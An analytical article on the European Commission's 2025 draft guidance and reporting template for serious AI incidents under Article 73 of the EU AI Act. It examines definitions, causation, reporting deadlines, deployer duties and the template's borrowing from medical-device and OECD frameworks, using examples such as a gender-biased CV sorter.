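# The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance and reporting template for serious AI incidents

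## What the AI Act required before the draft appeared

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Article 73 requires suppliers of certain AI systems to tell national authorities when a system has led to serious harm. On 26 September 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published draft guidance on this duty and a draft reporting form, and took comments until 7 November 2025. Because guidance can explain the law but not change it, the Commission had to work with the wording that the EU's legislators adopted in 2024, some of which is awkward.

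### Which systems, and whose duty

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a handful of practices, regulates "high-risk" systems strictly, requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and places no requirements on the rest. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission puts this last group at 85% of AI systems, an estimate from when it was preparing the law. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems.

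The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists two ways an AI system can be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, so software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws (or a safety component of such a product) and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, an AI component that keeps a lift's doors from closing on passengers would be high-risk if the lift needs that outside assessment.

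A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself, documents it and shows it to the authorities if they ask. If the judgement is correct, the provider has no reports to make under Article 73 for that system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most CV-sorting systems probably remain high-risk.

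Reporting involves three parties. The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. If a software firm sells a CV sorter to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that built the tool for its own recruiters would be both. The market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the Act. Its name comes from EU product-safety law, where such authorities deal with dangerous goods, and much of Article 73 suits faulty products better than biased hiring tools.

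The rejected applicant is not on this list. People who are harmed can complain to the authority under another article, but Article 73 gives them no role in the reporting.

### The four harms

Article 73 requires reports of "serious incidents". The meaning of that term is in Article 3(49), which on the European Commission's *Article 3* page begins "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" and continues with four harms:

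- (a) A person dies, or suffers serious harm to their health.
- (b) Critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption". Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks that essential services need, such as a power grid. Both adjectives have to hold, so a blackout that engineers fully reverse in an afternoon falls outside (b), however many homes lose power.
- (c) Someone breaches obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". The ban on sex discrimination in hiring is an obligation of this kind.
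- (d) There is serious harm to property or the environment.

Any one of the four is enough. But the harm must have happened, because the definition uses "leads to" rather than "could lead to". If a technician notices that the lift component has stopped detecting people and switches it off before anyone gets hurt, there is no serious incident. Some related EU laws go further. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, also requires organisations in critical sectors to report incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption, even if they haven't caused it.

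The definition applies the word "serious" to the harm to health in (a), the disruption in (b) and the harm to property or the environment in (d), but not to the fundamental-rights infringement in (c). Read literally, it therefore covers any such infringement, including one that affects a single job applicant. This would cover a wide range of breaches, because a great deal of EU law protects fundamental rights. Data protection is one of those rights, so even a minor data-protection breach by a high-risk system might need a report.

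Article 3(49) uses the word "serious" in three of the four points that define a serious incident, but not in the point on breaches of fundamental rights. The omission looks deliberate, and one can reasonably argue that any such breach is serious whatever its size. But the term being defined is "serious incident", and it would be strange if it covered trivial ones. Authorities might also receive more reports than they could handle if every breach counted. The Commission's draft takes the narrower view that only serious breaches count.

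### From harm to report

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system on the EU market must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, regardless of where the provider is based. A Danish firm whose lift component injures someone in Lyon must report to the French authority. If the same fault also injures someone in Turin, the firm must report in Italy as well.

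The provider must report immediately once it has established a link between its system and the serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of a link. It must also meet a final deadline, which runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The length of that deadline depends on what happened.

| What happened | When the provider must report | Outer limit, from awareness |
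|---|---|---|
| Any serious incident not listed below | Immediately after establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood | 15 days |
| A death | Immediately after establishing a causal link, or on suspecting one | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days |

A provider must report a death as soon as it suspects that the AI system caused it, and within 10 days at most. The limit is two days for some other incidents, such as a wrecked substation. Article 73 doesn't mention a causal finding in those cases, presumably because nobody could complete one in that time.

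Article 3(61) defines a "widespread infringement" as an act or omission, contrary to EU law protecting individuals, that harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests across several member states. The harm must affect people in at least two member states other than the one where the act took place or where the responsible company is based, or it must come from the same unlawful practice by the same operator, at the same time, in at least three. A CV sorter that screens out women in Spain, Poland and Italy at once could qualify, which would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. The inclusion of likely harm is hard to reconcile with the rest of Article 73, which covers serious incidents, where harm must already have occurred. It is unclear from the article whether a widespread infringement needs a report when it is not also a serious incident.

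Article 73 does not settle when the 15-day outer limit starts to run. A serious incident is by definition one in which an AI system led to the harm, so a provider could argue that it was not "aware" of one until it knew about the link. The 15 days would then begin only when the provider already had a duty to report immediately, and the limit would have almost no effect. It seems more sensible to start counting when the provider learns of the harm and has some reason to connect it with its system, because that would stop a provider from investigating for months before reporting.

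It is also unclear how the words "where applicable, the deployer" affect the 15-day deadline. The deployer will often find out first because it uses the system. Under Article 26(5), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Suppose the supermarket chain discovers the problem on 1 March and tells the software firm on 10 March. The firm has until 25 March to report if its 15 days run from when it learned of the problem, but only until 16 March if they run from when the chain did. A cautious provider would work to the earlier date and require prompt notice in its contracts. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary adjustments), and the deployer must make the report itself.

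Article 73(5) allows an incomplete initial report by the deadline, with a complete one to follow. When the deadline is two days, this will surely be normal practice.

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay and cooperate with the authorities. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for software because an engineer who finds a discriminatory model may first want to retrain it and overwrite the old version, which would destroy the best evidence of what went wrong.

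The authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation within seven days of receiving the report. In the worst cases, these include ordering a recall or withdrawing the product from the market. If the report concerns a fundamental-rights infringement, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it.

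Two paragraphs of Article 73 narrow the duty for providers who already report under other laws. If the provider of an Annex III system has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, it must report only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act. The same applies to AI in medical devices. Because these providers report under the AI Act only for infringements covered by point (c), the absence of the word "serious" from that point matters even more for them.

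Article 55(1)(c) places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can serve as the basis for many different products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, these providers have had to track serious incidents since 2 August 2025 and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. The September 2025 draft leaves this duty out and deals only with high-risk systems under Article 73.

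### What the Act left undefined

The 68 numbered definitions in the Act's original Article 3 do not include "incident", as the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 7 of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*. The omission matters for cases such as a CV sorter that works exactly as designed but has learned from past hiring decisions to mark women down. Nothing has broken, so it is hard to call this a malfunction. Whether it is an "incident" depends on whether the word means any harmful event or only a departure from expected performance. Other EU laws do not help much. The Medical Device Regulation counts a malfunction as one kind of incident, whereas Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists "incident or malfunctioning" as though they were different things. NIS2 defines an incident in terms of compromised data and network services, which has little to do with hiring.

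The Act also leaves "indirectly" undefined, and this matters more for the reporting duty. A CV sorter usually ranks applicants for a recruiter, who makes the decision. Credit scoring often works the same way, with a loan officer deciding. Article 26 itself requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to someone competent. If a human decision between output and harm broke the causal chain, much of Annex III would fall outside the reporting duty. If it never did, providers might have to report harms caused far more by a careless recruiter than by their software. The word "indirectly" allows for more than one step in the chain, but the Act does not specify how many, or how much the system's error must contribute.

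The Act also sets no minimum number of people and no test of gravity for fundamental-rights infringements under point (c), so a provider that finds one wrongly rejected applicant cannot tell from the text whether to report it. Elsewhere, the Act uses the word "serious" without specifying how much property damage or how long a disruption qualifies.

The legislators evidently anticipated some of this, because Article 73(7) requires the Commission to develop "dedicated guidance" to help providers comply with the basic reporting duty in Article 73(1). The Commission had to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025 and assess it regularly after that.

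The Commission missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for the guidance required by Article 73(7). The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement, dated 26 September 2025, came 55 days late and presented a draft for comment rather than the final guidance. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, so providers had about ten months to prepare with a draft instead of a full year with finished guidance. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, has since eased the pressure by postponing the high-risk rules on which the reporting duty depends. It left the wording of Articles 3(49) and 73 unchanged, so their undefined terms remain undefined.

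## The September 2025 draft: which incidents must be reported

The Commission tries to fill most of these gaps in paragraphs 7 to 36 of the draft guidance. To apply them, a provider has to decide whether something went wrong with its AI system, whether that caused the harm, whether a user's mistake takes the case out of scope, and whether the harm was serious enough to report. The guidance won't bind the courts even in its final form, but national authorities will probably follow it.

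### Incident or malfunction

In paragraph 8, the European Commission describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed. In paragraph 10, it describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that falls short of the performance its provider stated in the technical documentation. The Commission advises against treating the distinction as strict, and it matters little because either can make an event reportable.

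The Commission gives four examples of an incident or malfunction: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. This is a low bar, because every classifier misclassifies sometimes. If a provider states 95% accuracy in its documentation and the system achieves exactly that, each wrong answer is still a misclassification, and so apparently an incident or malfunction. Medical-device law is more lenient about known imperfections. Manufacturers report expected side-effects as trends, not case by case, according to MDCG's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), guidance from a committee of member-state representatives that the Commission chairs. Article 73 has no separate channel for reporting trends.

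A CV sorter that has learned to mark women down also seems to count, even if it behaves exactly as it did at release. Nobody planned for it to penalise women, and the Commission uses discriminatory recruitment tools as examples later in the draft. Paragraph 63 is harder to reconcile with a definition based on unplanned deviations. It describes a tool that infers genetic predispositions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their insurance premiums without their consent. The Commission gives this as a possible serious incident, even though the inferences may be correct and the tool may do just what its designers wanted.

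### Causation

Under paragraph 13, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause when the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened without it. The law firm DLA Piper, in *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), calls this the "but for" test. "In its concrete form" means the harm as it actually happened. If an AI tool misses a tumour and the patient dies in March instead of a year later, the error counts as a cause of the death in March, even if the illness was always going to be fatal.

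Often nobody can be sure what would have happened otherwise, so the Commission adds an alternative test in brackets, that the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". The wording is garbled and seems to contain two standards. Suppose prompt detection would have given a patient a 40% chance of survival. She would probably have died anyway, so the missed tumour fails a "more probable" test, but 40% is arguably a reasonable likelihood. Article 73 itself requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely, so a provider that applied the stricter standard would risk breaching it. MDCG is clearer. Manufacturers must report if they cannot reasonably exclude the device as a contributory cause, and when in doubt.

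The Commission adds that causation can be indirect, through what it calls "secondary effects", and gives four examples:

- An AI system misreads a medical image, the physician makes a wrong diagnosis or treatment decision, and the patient suffers harm.
- A credit-scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses the loan.
- A system wrongly classes a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
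- A recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the applications that are left.

DLA Piper applies the but-for test only to direct causation. Applying it to indirect causation as well seems more natural, because the draft would otherwise contain no test for indirect causation. On that reading, an AI system's error still counts as a cause when a human decision comes between the output and the harm, as long as the harm would not have happened without the error. This resolves the biggest question that the word "indirectly" left open for Annex III.

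The but-for test sets no limit on how remote a harm can be, though, and the Commission does not discuss one. If a credit score leads a bank to wrongly refuse a loan, the bakery that needed it closes, and the baker's assistant then falls behind on the rent and loses her flat, the score was a necessary condition for both the closure and the loss of the flat.

*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), by another law firm, Latham & Watkins, concludes from these examples that the Commission envisions a broad reporting duty. That is right about causation, but causation is only one of the conditions for reporting. The two medical examples would mostly fall outside Article 73, because diagnostic software is usually a medical device, and providers of medical devices report only fundamental-rights infringements under the AI Act. The obstacle to reporting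 the refused loan is the scale of the incident.

### Errors by the user

Paragraph 14 limits causation to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". Article 3(13) of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour". A provider may therefore still have to report an incident involving user misuse if that misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

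A radiologist's AI tool might mark a chest X-ray as clear when it shows a tumour, and she might agree and send the patient home. Her error is hard to call unexpected, even if a more careful colleague might have spotted the tumour. The tool is meant to be relied on, and Article 14 of the Act warns about over-reliance ("automation bias"). If her mistake took the case out of scope, the Commission's own medical-imaging example would be out of scope too.

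Other mistakes are harder to classify. A hospital that is short of staff might skip the second human reading that the tool's instructions require, which is misuse but easy to foresee. A doctor might use a tool for adults on a newborn. MDCG classes such off-label use as "abnormal use", which manufacturers have to document but not report. Under the draft, it could well be foreseeable misuse, because doctors often use products off-label, and the misuse would then not take the case out of scope.

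MDCG also makes a useful distinction that the Commission did not adopt. A user's mistake is not an incident if it came from inattention or a lapse of memory, but it is if the device's design led to it, for instance through a confusing screen. This seems better than the test in paragraph 14, because a manufacturer can more easily investigate what caused a mistake than establish whether it was "unexpected", and by whom.

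The draft also doesn't address cases where the harm required both a wrong output and an unexpected user error. Providers can start from Article 9 of the Act, which requires them to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse in advance. A provider can hardly call an error unexpected if its own risk file describes it. Paragraph 14 probably works for strange and deliberate uses, but it excludes almost no cases where professionals trust a wrong output.

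### How bad the harm must be

The Commission adapts its list of serious harms to health from MDCG's guidance. These can include life-threatening illness or injury, permanent or temporary impairment of the body, hospitalisation, chronic disease, harm to a foetus, and psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning. Treatment to prevent an impairment also counts, and "additional unplanned medical treatment" is enough, so a broken wrist would qualify. The medical-device rules are still broader than the AI Act because they also cover events that might have led to such harm but didn't.

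A disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to meet the threshold. It can be serious if it threatens lives or physical safety, destroys key infrastructure, or causes "disruption in social and economic activities". Even a morning of cancelled trains disrupts such activities, so it is mainly the irreversibility requirement that limits what must be reported. To judge irreversibility, the Commission looks at whether the operator must rebuild physical infrastructure, whether soil, water or air is contaminated, and whether essential records cannot be reliably restored. It also counts the loss of a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. Such a loss is strictly speaking reversible, so the Commission is using the word a little loosely. If irreversibility is still unclear when the two-day limit expires, the provider should send an initial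 report.

Under the draft, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss in value are "not decisive", but should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a lift that cost €60,000, this minimum is €3,000. If an AI fault bends the doors and the lift is out of use until a €2,000 repair, the damage is too small to be serious. A fault that ruins €4,000 of panelling exceeds the minimum, but the damage is not serious if the lift still runs.

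The draft sets no minimum in euros. On a literal reading, a machine that crushes a €40 chair causes serious harm to property, because the chair loses 100% of its purchase price. A footnote presumably prevents that result by saying that seriousness should generally reflect scale and monetary value. The Commission also wants providers to consider cultural and historical significance, but a medieval church has no purchase price from which to calculate 5%. Providers should also consider the effect on people's livelihoods, the permanence of the damage and any knock-on effects, but the draft does not rank these against the usability test.

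To assess environmental harm, the Commission draws on two EU directives, on environmental liability and environmental crime. The relevant factors are the state of the environment beforehand and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The draft gives contamination of environmental resources and disruption of natural ecosystems as examples, without indicating their scale. The list ends with an ellipsis in square brackets, so the Commission had evidently not finished it.

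### Fundamental rights

Many Annex III systems assess people for jobs, loans, school places or asylum. These systems rarely injure anyone or damage anything, so most of their serious incidents will be fundamental-rights infringements under point (c) of the definition. The threshold for those infringements therefore determines how much of Annex III the reporting duty covers in practice.

Point (c) lacks the word "serious", but in paragraph 24 the Commission reads it narrowly because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. In paragraph 25 it adds that under a broader reading, authorities could receive information they don't need to act on or know about. The narrow reading makes sense as policy, but the textual argument for it is weaker. Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", so the Commission can't easily use that term to exclude incidents that the definition includes.

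The Commission also applies its narrow reading to an unsuitable phrase, "intended to protect fundamental rights", which describes the kind of law broken. Reading it narrowly might exclude a consumer rule that protects privacy only incidentally. But the Commission wants to separate small breaches of anti-discrimination law from large ones, and a narrow reading of this phrase would not do that.

Under paragraph 26, providers should report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", the Charter being the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The interference must be both significant and large-scale. If a facial-recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong man and he spends two nights in a cell, the interference with his liberty is significant, but it affects only one person, so on the face of it the provider has nothing to report. Oddly,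 if he had broken his wrist during the arrest, the provider might have to report that as harm to health.

One good reason to require scale is that a single rejection by a CV sorter reveals very little, and bias often becomes visible only across hundreds of decisions. Requiring scale also fits one of the Commission's stated aims, which is to help authorities identify "potentially harmful patterns". But the same sentence in the draft calls for an early warning system, and a scale requirement would delay reports until infringements are already large.

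The draft has no number for "large scale". It has three examples instead:

- A recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.
- A credit-scoring system excludes certain categories of people, such as those with names from a certain region or homes in certain neighbourhoods.
- A biometric identification system frequently misidentifies people of different "ethical background", which must be a slip for "ethnic".

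None of these examples mentions how many people the system affected, but all describe a pattern that works against a whole group. So do later examples in the draft, in which a power-management system "systematically" cuts electricity to low-income areas and a lending model that uses postcodes produces "systemic" rejections in mostly minority neighbourhoods. "Large scale" may therefore mean "systematic", in which case a biased CV sorter at a firm with 40 applicants would be reportable. The examples fit this reading better, but "large scale" ordinarily refers to numbers. The AI Office's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting* asked respondents for cases on both sides of the line, so the Commission was apparently unsure where it falls.

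Either way, the refused loan in paragraph 13, where one person loses a loan because of a wrong credit score, doesn't fit the definition of a serious incident. Her health is unharmed, and a loan she never received is not damaged property, so only point (c) is left. A single mistaken refusal is not large in scale, and if the error was random, it is not systematic either. It may not even breach a law that protects fundamental rights, since lenders are allowed to turn people down. Paragraph 13 may be meant to illustrate only causation, but a provider reading it could easily conclude that it must report every wrongly refused loan. Latham & Watkins treated the loan, alongside the medical case, as an example of the duty's breadth. The final guidance could fix this by describing a pattern of wrongly refused loans instead of a single one.

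### Widespread infringements

Article 73 left it unclear whether a widespread infringement must be reported when it is not also a serious incident. The Commission says in paragraph 32 of the draft that it need not be. This fits Article 73(1), which requires reports only of serious incidents, though paragraph 4 of the draft still describes the duty as covering widespread infringements too. As a result, no report is required when harm is only likely, even though likely harm is enough to meet the definition of a widespread infringement.

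The infringement must harm "collective interests", which the Commission describes as interests that a group of people shares, such as environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. The Commission reads "act or omission" broadly, to include anything causally related to the high-risk system, and takes "concurrently" to mean at the same time.

### A CV sorter in three member states

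Suppose an Irish software firm sells a CV-screening tool to a Spanish supermarket chain with shops in Spain, Poland and Italy. The tool, trained on past hiring decisions, passes 30% of male applicants to the recruiters but only 12% of equally qualified women, and the recruiters never see the other applicants.

The sorter has misclassified applicants in a way nobody planned, so there is an incident or malfunction. Causation depends on how one describes the harm. If 1,000 women apply, a fair sorter would pass 300 and this one passes 120, so the bias shuts out about 180. But it rejects 880 women in total, so each rejected woman had only about a one-in-five chance of getting through a fair sort. If the harm is the lost chance to reach a recruiter, no rejected woman meets the "more probable" test, even though the bias clearly denied about 180 of them that chance.

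The harm is better understood as the unequal treatment itself. EU law prohibits treating a woman less favourably because of her sex, whether or not she would have got the job. That treatment would not have occurred without the fault in the sorter, so the but-for test is easy to meet.

The chain used the sorter for its intended purpose, and recruiters can be expected to trust a shortlist. Paragraph 14 might help the firm if a manager had ignored the instructions and given the sorter only men's CVs as models of a good employee. Even then, the firm would have to show that nobody could have foreseen this.

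To be reportable, the discrimination must also interfere significantly with a Charter right on a large scale. The ban on sex discrimination in hiring protects such a right, and exclusion from work interferes with it significantly. "Large scale" could refer to numbers or to a systematic pattern, but discrimination across a chain's shops in three countries should count either way. The firm therefore has a serious incident to report. With one shop and 30 applicants, the answer would depend on which meaning applies.

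It is probably also a widespread infringement. Point (a) of Article 3(61) requires at least two affected member states besides the home state of the act or the company. If the home state is Ireland, there are three others. If it is Spain, there are still two, Poland and Italy. Point (b) is met because the same operator is engaging in the same practice in three member states at once. The main doubt is whether equal access to jobs is a collective interest. It is not among the Commission's examples, but it fits the Commission's explanation because women share that interest as a group.

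The firm then has two days to report instead of 15, which it may not realise at first. Suppose it finds the bias in its Spanish data on 10 March and in the Polish and Italian data on 20 March. If the Spanish bias was already a serious incident, the 15-day limit expires on 25 March. The later discovery starts a two-day limit, which expires on 22 March. The draft has no rule for an incident that changes category, but MDCG covers the similar case of a patient who dies after the manufacturer has learned of a serious incident. A new period starts when the manufacturer learns of the death, and the earlier of the two deadlines applies. By analogy, the firm would have to report in Spain, Poland and Italy by 22 March.

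## The September 2025 draft: who reports, on what form, and how it fits other regimes

The Irish firm in the CV-sorter example knew that its tool had done harm in Spain, Poland and Italy. Many providers will know less because they see little of how customers use their software. Under paragraph 37 of the draft guidance, a provider that doesn't know exactly where a serious incident occurred should use the deployer's business location. For a Spanish supermarket chain, that could mean Spain alone, even if many of the rejected women had applied to Polish shops. The European Commission also doesn't explain where an online rejection "occurs", which could be the applicant's home, the shop with the vacancy or the head office where recruiters read the shortlist.

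Paragraph 37 is already out of date for some providers. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), providers under the AI Office's exclusive jurisdiction must report serious incidents to that office under the AI Omnibus.

### When the deployer has to step in

When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider "immediately", which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours (paragraph 47). If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer may treat it as unreachable, and the provider's duties pass to the deployer.

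Together, these two periods are too long for the most urgent cases. Suppose the supermarket chain discovers at noon on Monday that the sorter is screening out women in three countries. It has until noon on Tuesday to tell the software firm, and it can't treat the firm as unreachable until noon on Wednesday. But a widespread infringement must be reported within two days, which may be counted from when the deployer becomes aware of it. The chain could therefore become responsible for reporting around when the deadline passes.

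In less urgent cases, 24 hours may be too short. If the chain writes on a Friday evening and the firm has no weekend staff, the firm counts as unreachable by Saturday evening. The chain would then have to file the report, investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It could stop using the sorter, but it couldn't examine training data it has never seen. The phrase "mutatis mutandis" in Article 26 presumably means that a deployer doesn't have to do the impossible, but the draft doesn't confirm this. It also has no rule for what happens when the firm answers on Monday.

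Police forces and other law-enforcement deployers are exempt from passing on sensitive operational data, according to the European Commission's page on Article 26.

### Preserving the evidence

In paragraph 42 the European Commission reads the ban on altering a system before telling the authorities as covering "any change" that could hamper their assessment or measures. Paragraph 43 lists what to consider:

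- whether the change affects components directly involved in the incident, for instance through a software update or a new configuration;
- whether it makes data unavailable to investigators, for instance by overwriting the training data or disabling monitoring tools;
- whether it makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct, for instance by modifying log files or the decision-making algorithm.

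On this reading, even a routine monthly update could count as tampering if it goes out before the provider has told the authorities. But the provider only has to inform them, not get their permission. A firm that finds its sorter rejecting women can therefore notify the authority and repair the model the same day, which is surely right, because the discrimination would otherwise continue. The draft doesn't mention keeping a full copy of the old model, its training data and its logs, which would remove most of the danger to the evidence.

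Deployers hold some of the evidence too. Article 26(6) requires them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Bias can take longer than that to detect, and by then a deployer may have lawfully deleted the records of the early decisions.

Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, which under paragraph 45 includes "communicating and reacting" within a reasonable time and at most 24 hours. This limit makes sense only for a first response, such as acknowledging a letter, because a company can't usually explain within a day why a model treats two groups differently.

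This part of the draft is unfinished. Paragraphs 41, 43, 45 and 48 each contain an ellipsis in square brackets where an example or a further item should be. Paragraph 46 is meant to explain when a provider must deal with a notified body (an outside organisation that assesses products before sale), but stops after the words "is considered relevant if:". Paragraph 54, on the Commission's own role, consists of the note "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System". The last gap is the most important because one aim of the guidance is an early warning system. National authorities must report every serious incident to the Commission, but the draft doesn't explain how a warning from Spain would reach the authority in Poland.

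### The form

The draft template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has five sections:

- Section 1 is administrative. It has spaces for the authority, the dates and the type of report (initial, follow-up, combined or final). The submitter then classifies the incident using eight tick-boxes: death, harm to health, disruption of the management of critical infrastructure, disruption of its operation, fundamental-rights infringement, harm to property, harm to the environment, and "all other reportable incidents". There is also a space for reports already made under other laws.
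- Section 2 identifies the AI system by its registration number in the EU database, its intended purpose, its model and serial numbers, and its software version.
- Section 3 describes the incident. In one free-text box, the submitter explains what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". Other fields cover the estimated number of users affected, the operator at the time, any remedial action and the person who first reported the problem.
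- Section 4 contains the provider's analysis. Early reports give preliminary findings and planned investigations. A final report gives the root cause and states whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment.
- Section 5 leaves room for comments, above a statement on fault.

The Commission has since published a separate template for general-purpose models, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

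A provider can mark its final report "non-reportable" and explain why. This option is useful when the deadline is two days, because a provider might report the loss of essential records as irreversible and then restore them from a backup on the fifth day. The medical-device form has the same option. According to the *Incident report* page of Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, a manufacturer must still file a final report if its investigation shows that the event did not meet the criteria.

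Under the statement on fault, submitting the report does not mean that the provider or the authority has concluded that the contents are complete or accurate, that the system failed, or that it contributed to the alleged incident. This should reassure a company whose lawyers would otherwise advise it to delay reporting. But the statement covers only the act of submitting, and it does not stop a rejected applicant's lawyer from using the root-cause analysis if it is disclosed in court.

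### A form for medical devices

Much of the template comes almost word for word from the European Commission's *Manufacturer Incident Report*, the form that medical device manufacturers use. Version 7.2.1 of that form has the same five-part layout, the same fields for catalogue and lot numbers, and nearly the same statement on fault. The AI template even has a "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability", although the AI Act uses the term "provider". That label and "All other reportable incidents" both appear in the newer version 7.3.1, according to documentation from the software vendor Veeva. Lot numbers can help trace a faulty batch of pacemakers but are of little use for CV-sorting software that runs on the firm's own servers.

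Some of the borrowing causes problems. Version 7.3.1 has separate fields for the day the manufacturer learned of the incident and the day it learned that the incident was reportable, according to Emergo by UL's *European Commission releases new management incident report form and help text*. The AI template keeps only the second and adds a date of "detection", without specifying by whom. Article 73's time limits run from awareness of the incident, so an authority may be unable to tell from the form whether a report was late.

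The count of "users affected" is worse. The medical form has a field for the number of patients involved. A CV sorter might have a dozen users, all recruiters, and harm hundreds of applicants, but a firm that took the field literally would enter 12. The authority needs the number of applicants, because the draft makes large scale a condition for reporting fundamental-rights infringements.

The form also has no field for the right or law at stake, or for the group affected, so the same box would be ticked for sex discrimination as for a privacy breach. It has no box for a widespread infringement either, despite the shorter deadline for reporting one. A provider might tick "all other reportable incidents", since that box has no other obvious purpose because the remaining seven already cover the four harms in the Act.

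The Commission also left out parts of the medical form that would have suited AI. Device manufacturers list the countries where they sell the product and compare the number of similar incidents each year with the number of devices on the market. The list of countries would help an authority spot a widespread infringement, and the yearly counts would help it find the "potentially harmful patterns" that the draft guidance is supposed to reveal.

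### How far it matches the OECD

In paragraph 3 the European Commission states that incident monitoring under the Act "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents from news reports, and the OECD plans to open it to direct submissions, as its article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* explains. A Commission official, Irina Orssich, co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD's definitions and reporting framework, so one would expect a close match.

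The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drew partly on the proposed AI Act, and it shares the EU definition's four-part list of harms and the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to". But the OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly do so a "hazard". In the Commission's draft, an incident is the deviation in performance that comes before any harm. If a CV sorter misreads an application and a recruiter corrects it in time, that is an incident under the draft and at most a hazard under the OECD definition. Article 73 would not require a report in this case, but the difference could easily mislead anyone comparing EU and OECD statistics on "incidents".

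The OECD's definition of a serious incident is also wider in several ways:

- It covers the development of AI as well as its use, so training a model on copyrighted work without permission could qualify.
- It includes use outside the intended purpose and deliberate misuse, whereas the draft excludes wrong and unexpected use.
- It includes serious harm to "communities", which the Act does not mention. Perset and Aranda would place some harms to democracy here. In the Commission's draft, democratic institutions appear only as an example of a collective interest.
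- It counts financial loss as harm to property.

The OECD's wording on fundamental rights supports the Commission's reading. Perset and Aranda require a "serious" violation or breach, a word the Act omits but the Commission reads into it. But they let each jurisdiction decide what is serious, and they don't require large scale. They also note that smaller incidents can add up to a serious one. The Commission could have applied that idea to biased hiring tools, where the harm lies in a pattern of rejections that each look minor.

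The forms have less in common. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) began with 88 possible criteria from four existing resources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. The table compares those seven, and some optional ones, with the Commission's template.

| OECD criterion | Status | Draft EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Mandatory | No field |
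| Description | Mandatory | Free text |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Mandatory | "Likely causality", within the free text |
| Submitter | Mandatory | Yes, with fewer categories |
| Supporting material | Mandatory | No field |
| Severity | Mandatory | No field |
| Type of harm | Mandatory | Tick-boxes, with none for psychological or reputational harm |
| System name and version | Optional | Yes |
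| Action taken | Optional | Yes |
| Effect on human rights | Optional | Tick-box, with no space to name the right |
| Groups affected | Optional | No field |
| Use in an unintended way | Optional | No field |
| Link to training data | Optional | No field |
| Level of autonomy | Optional | No field |

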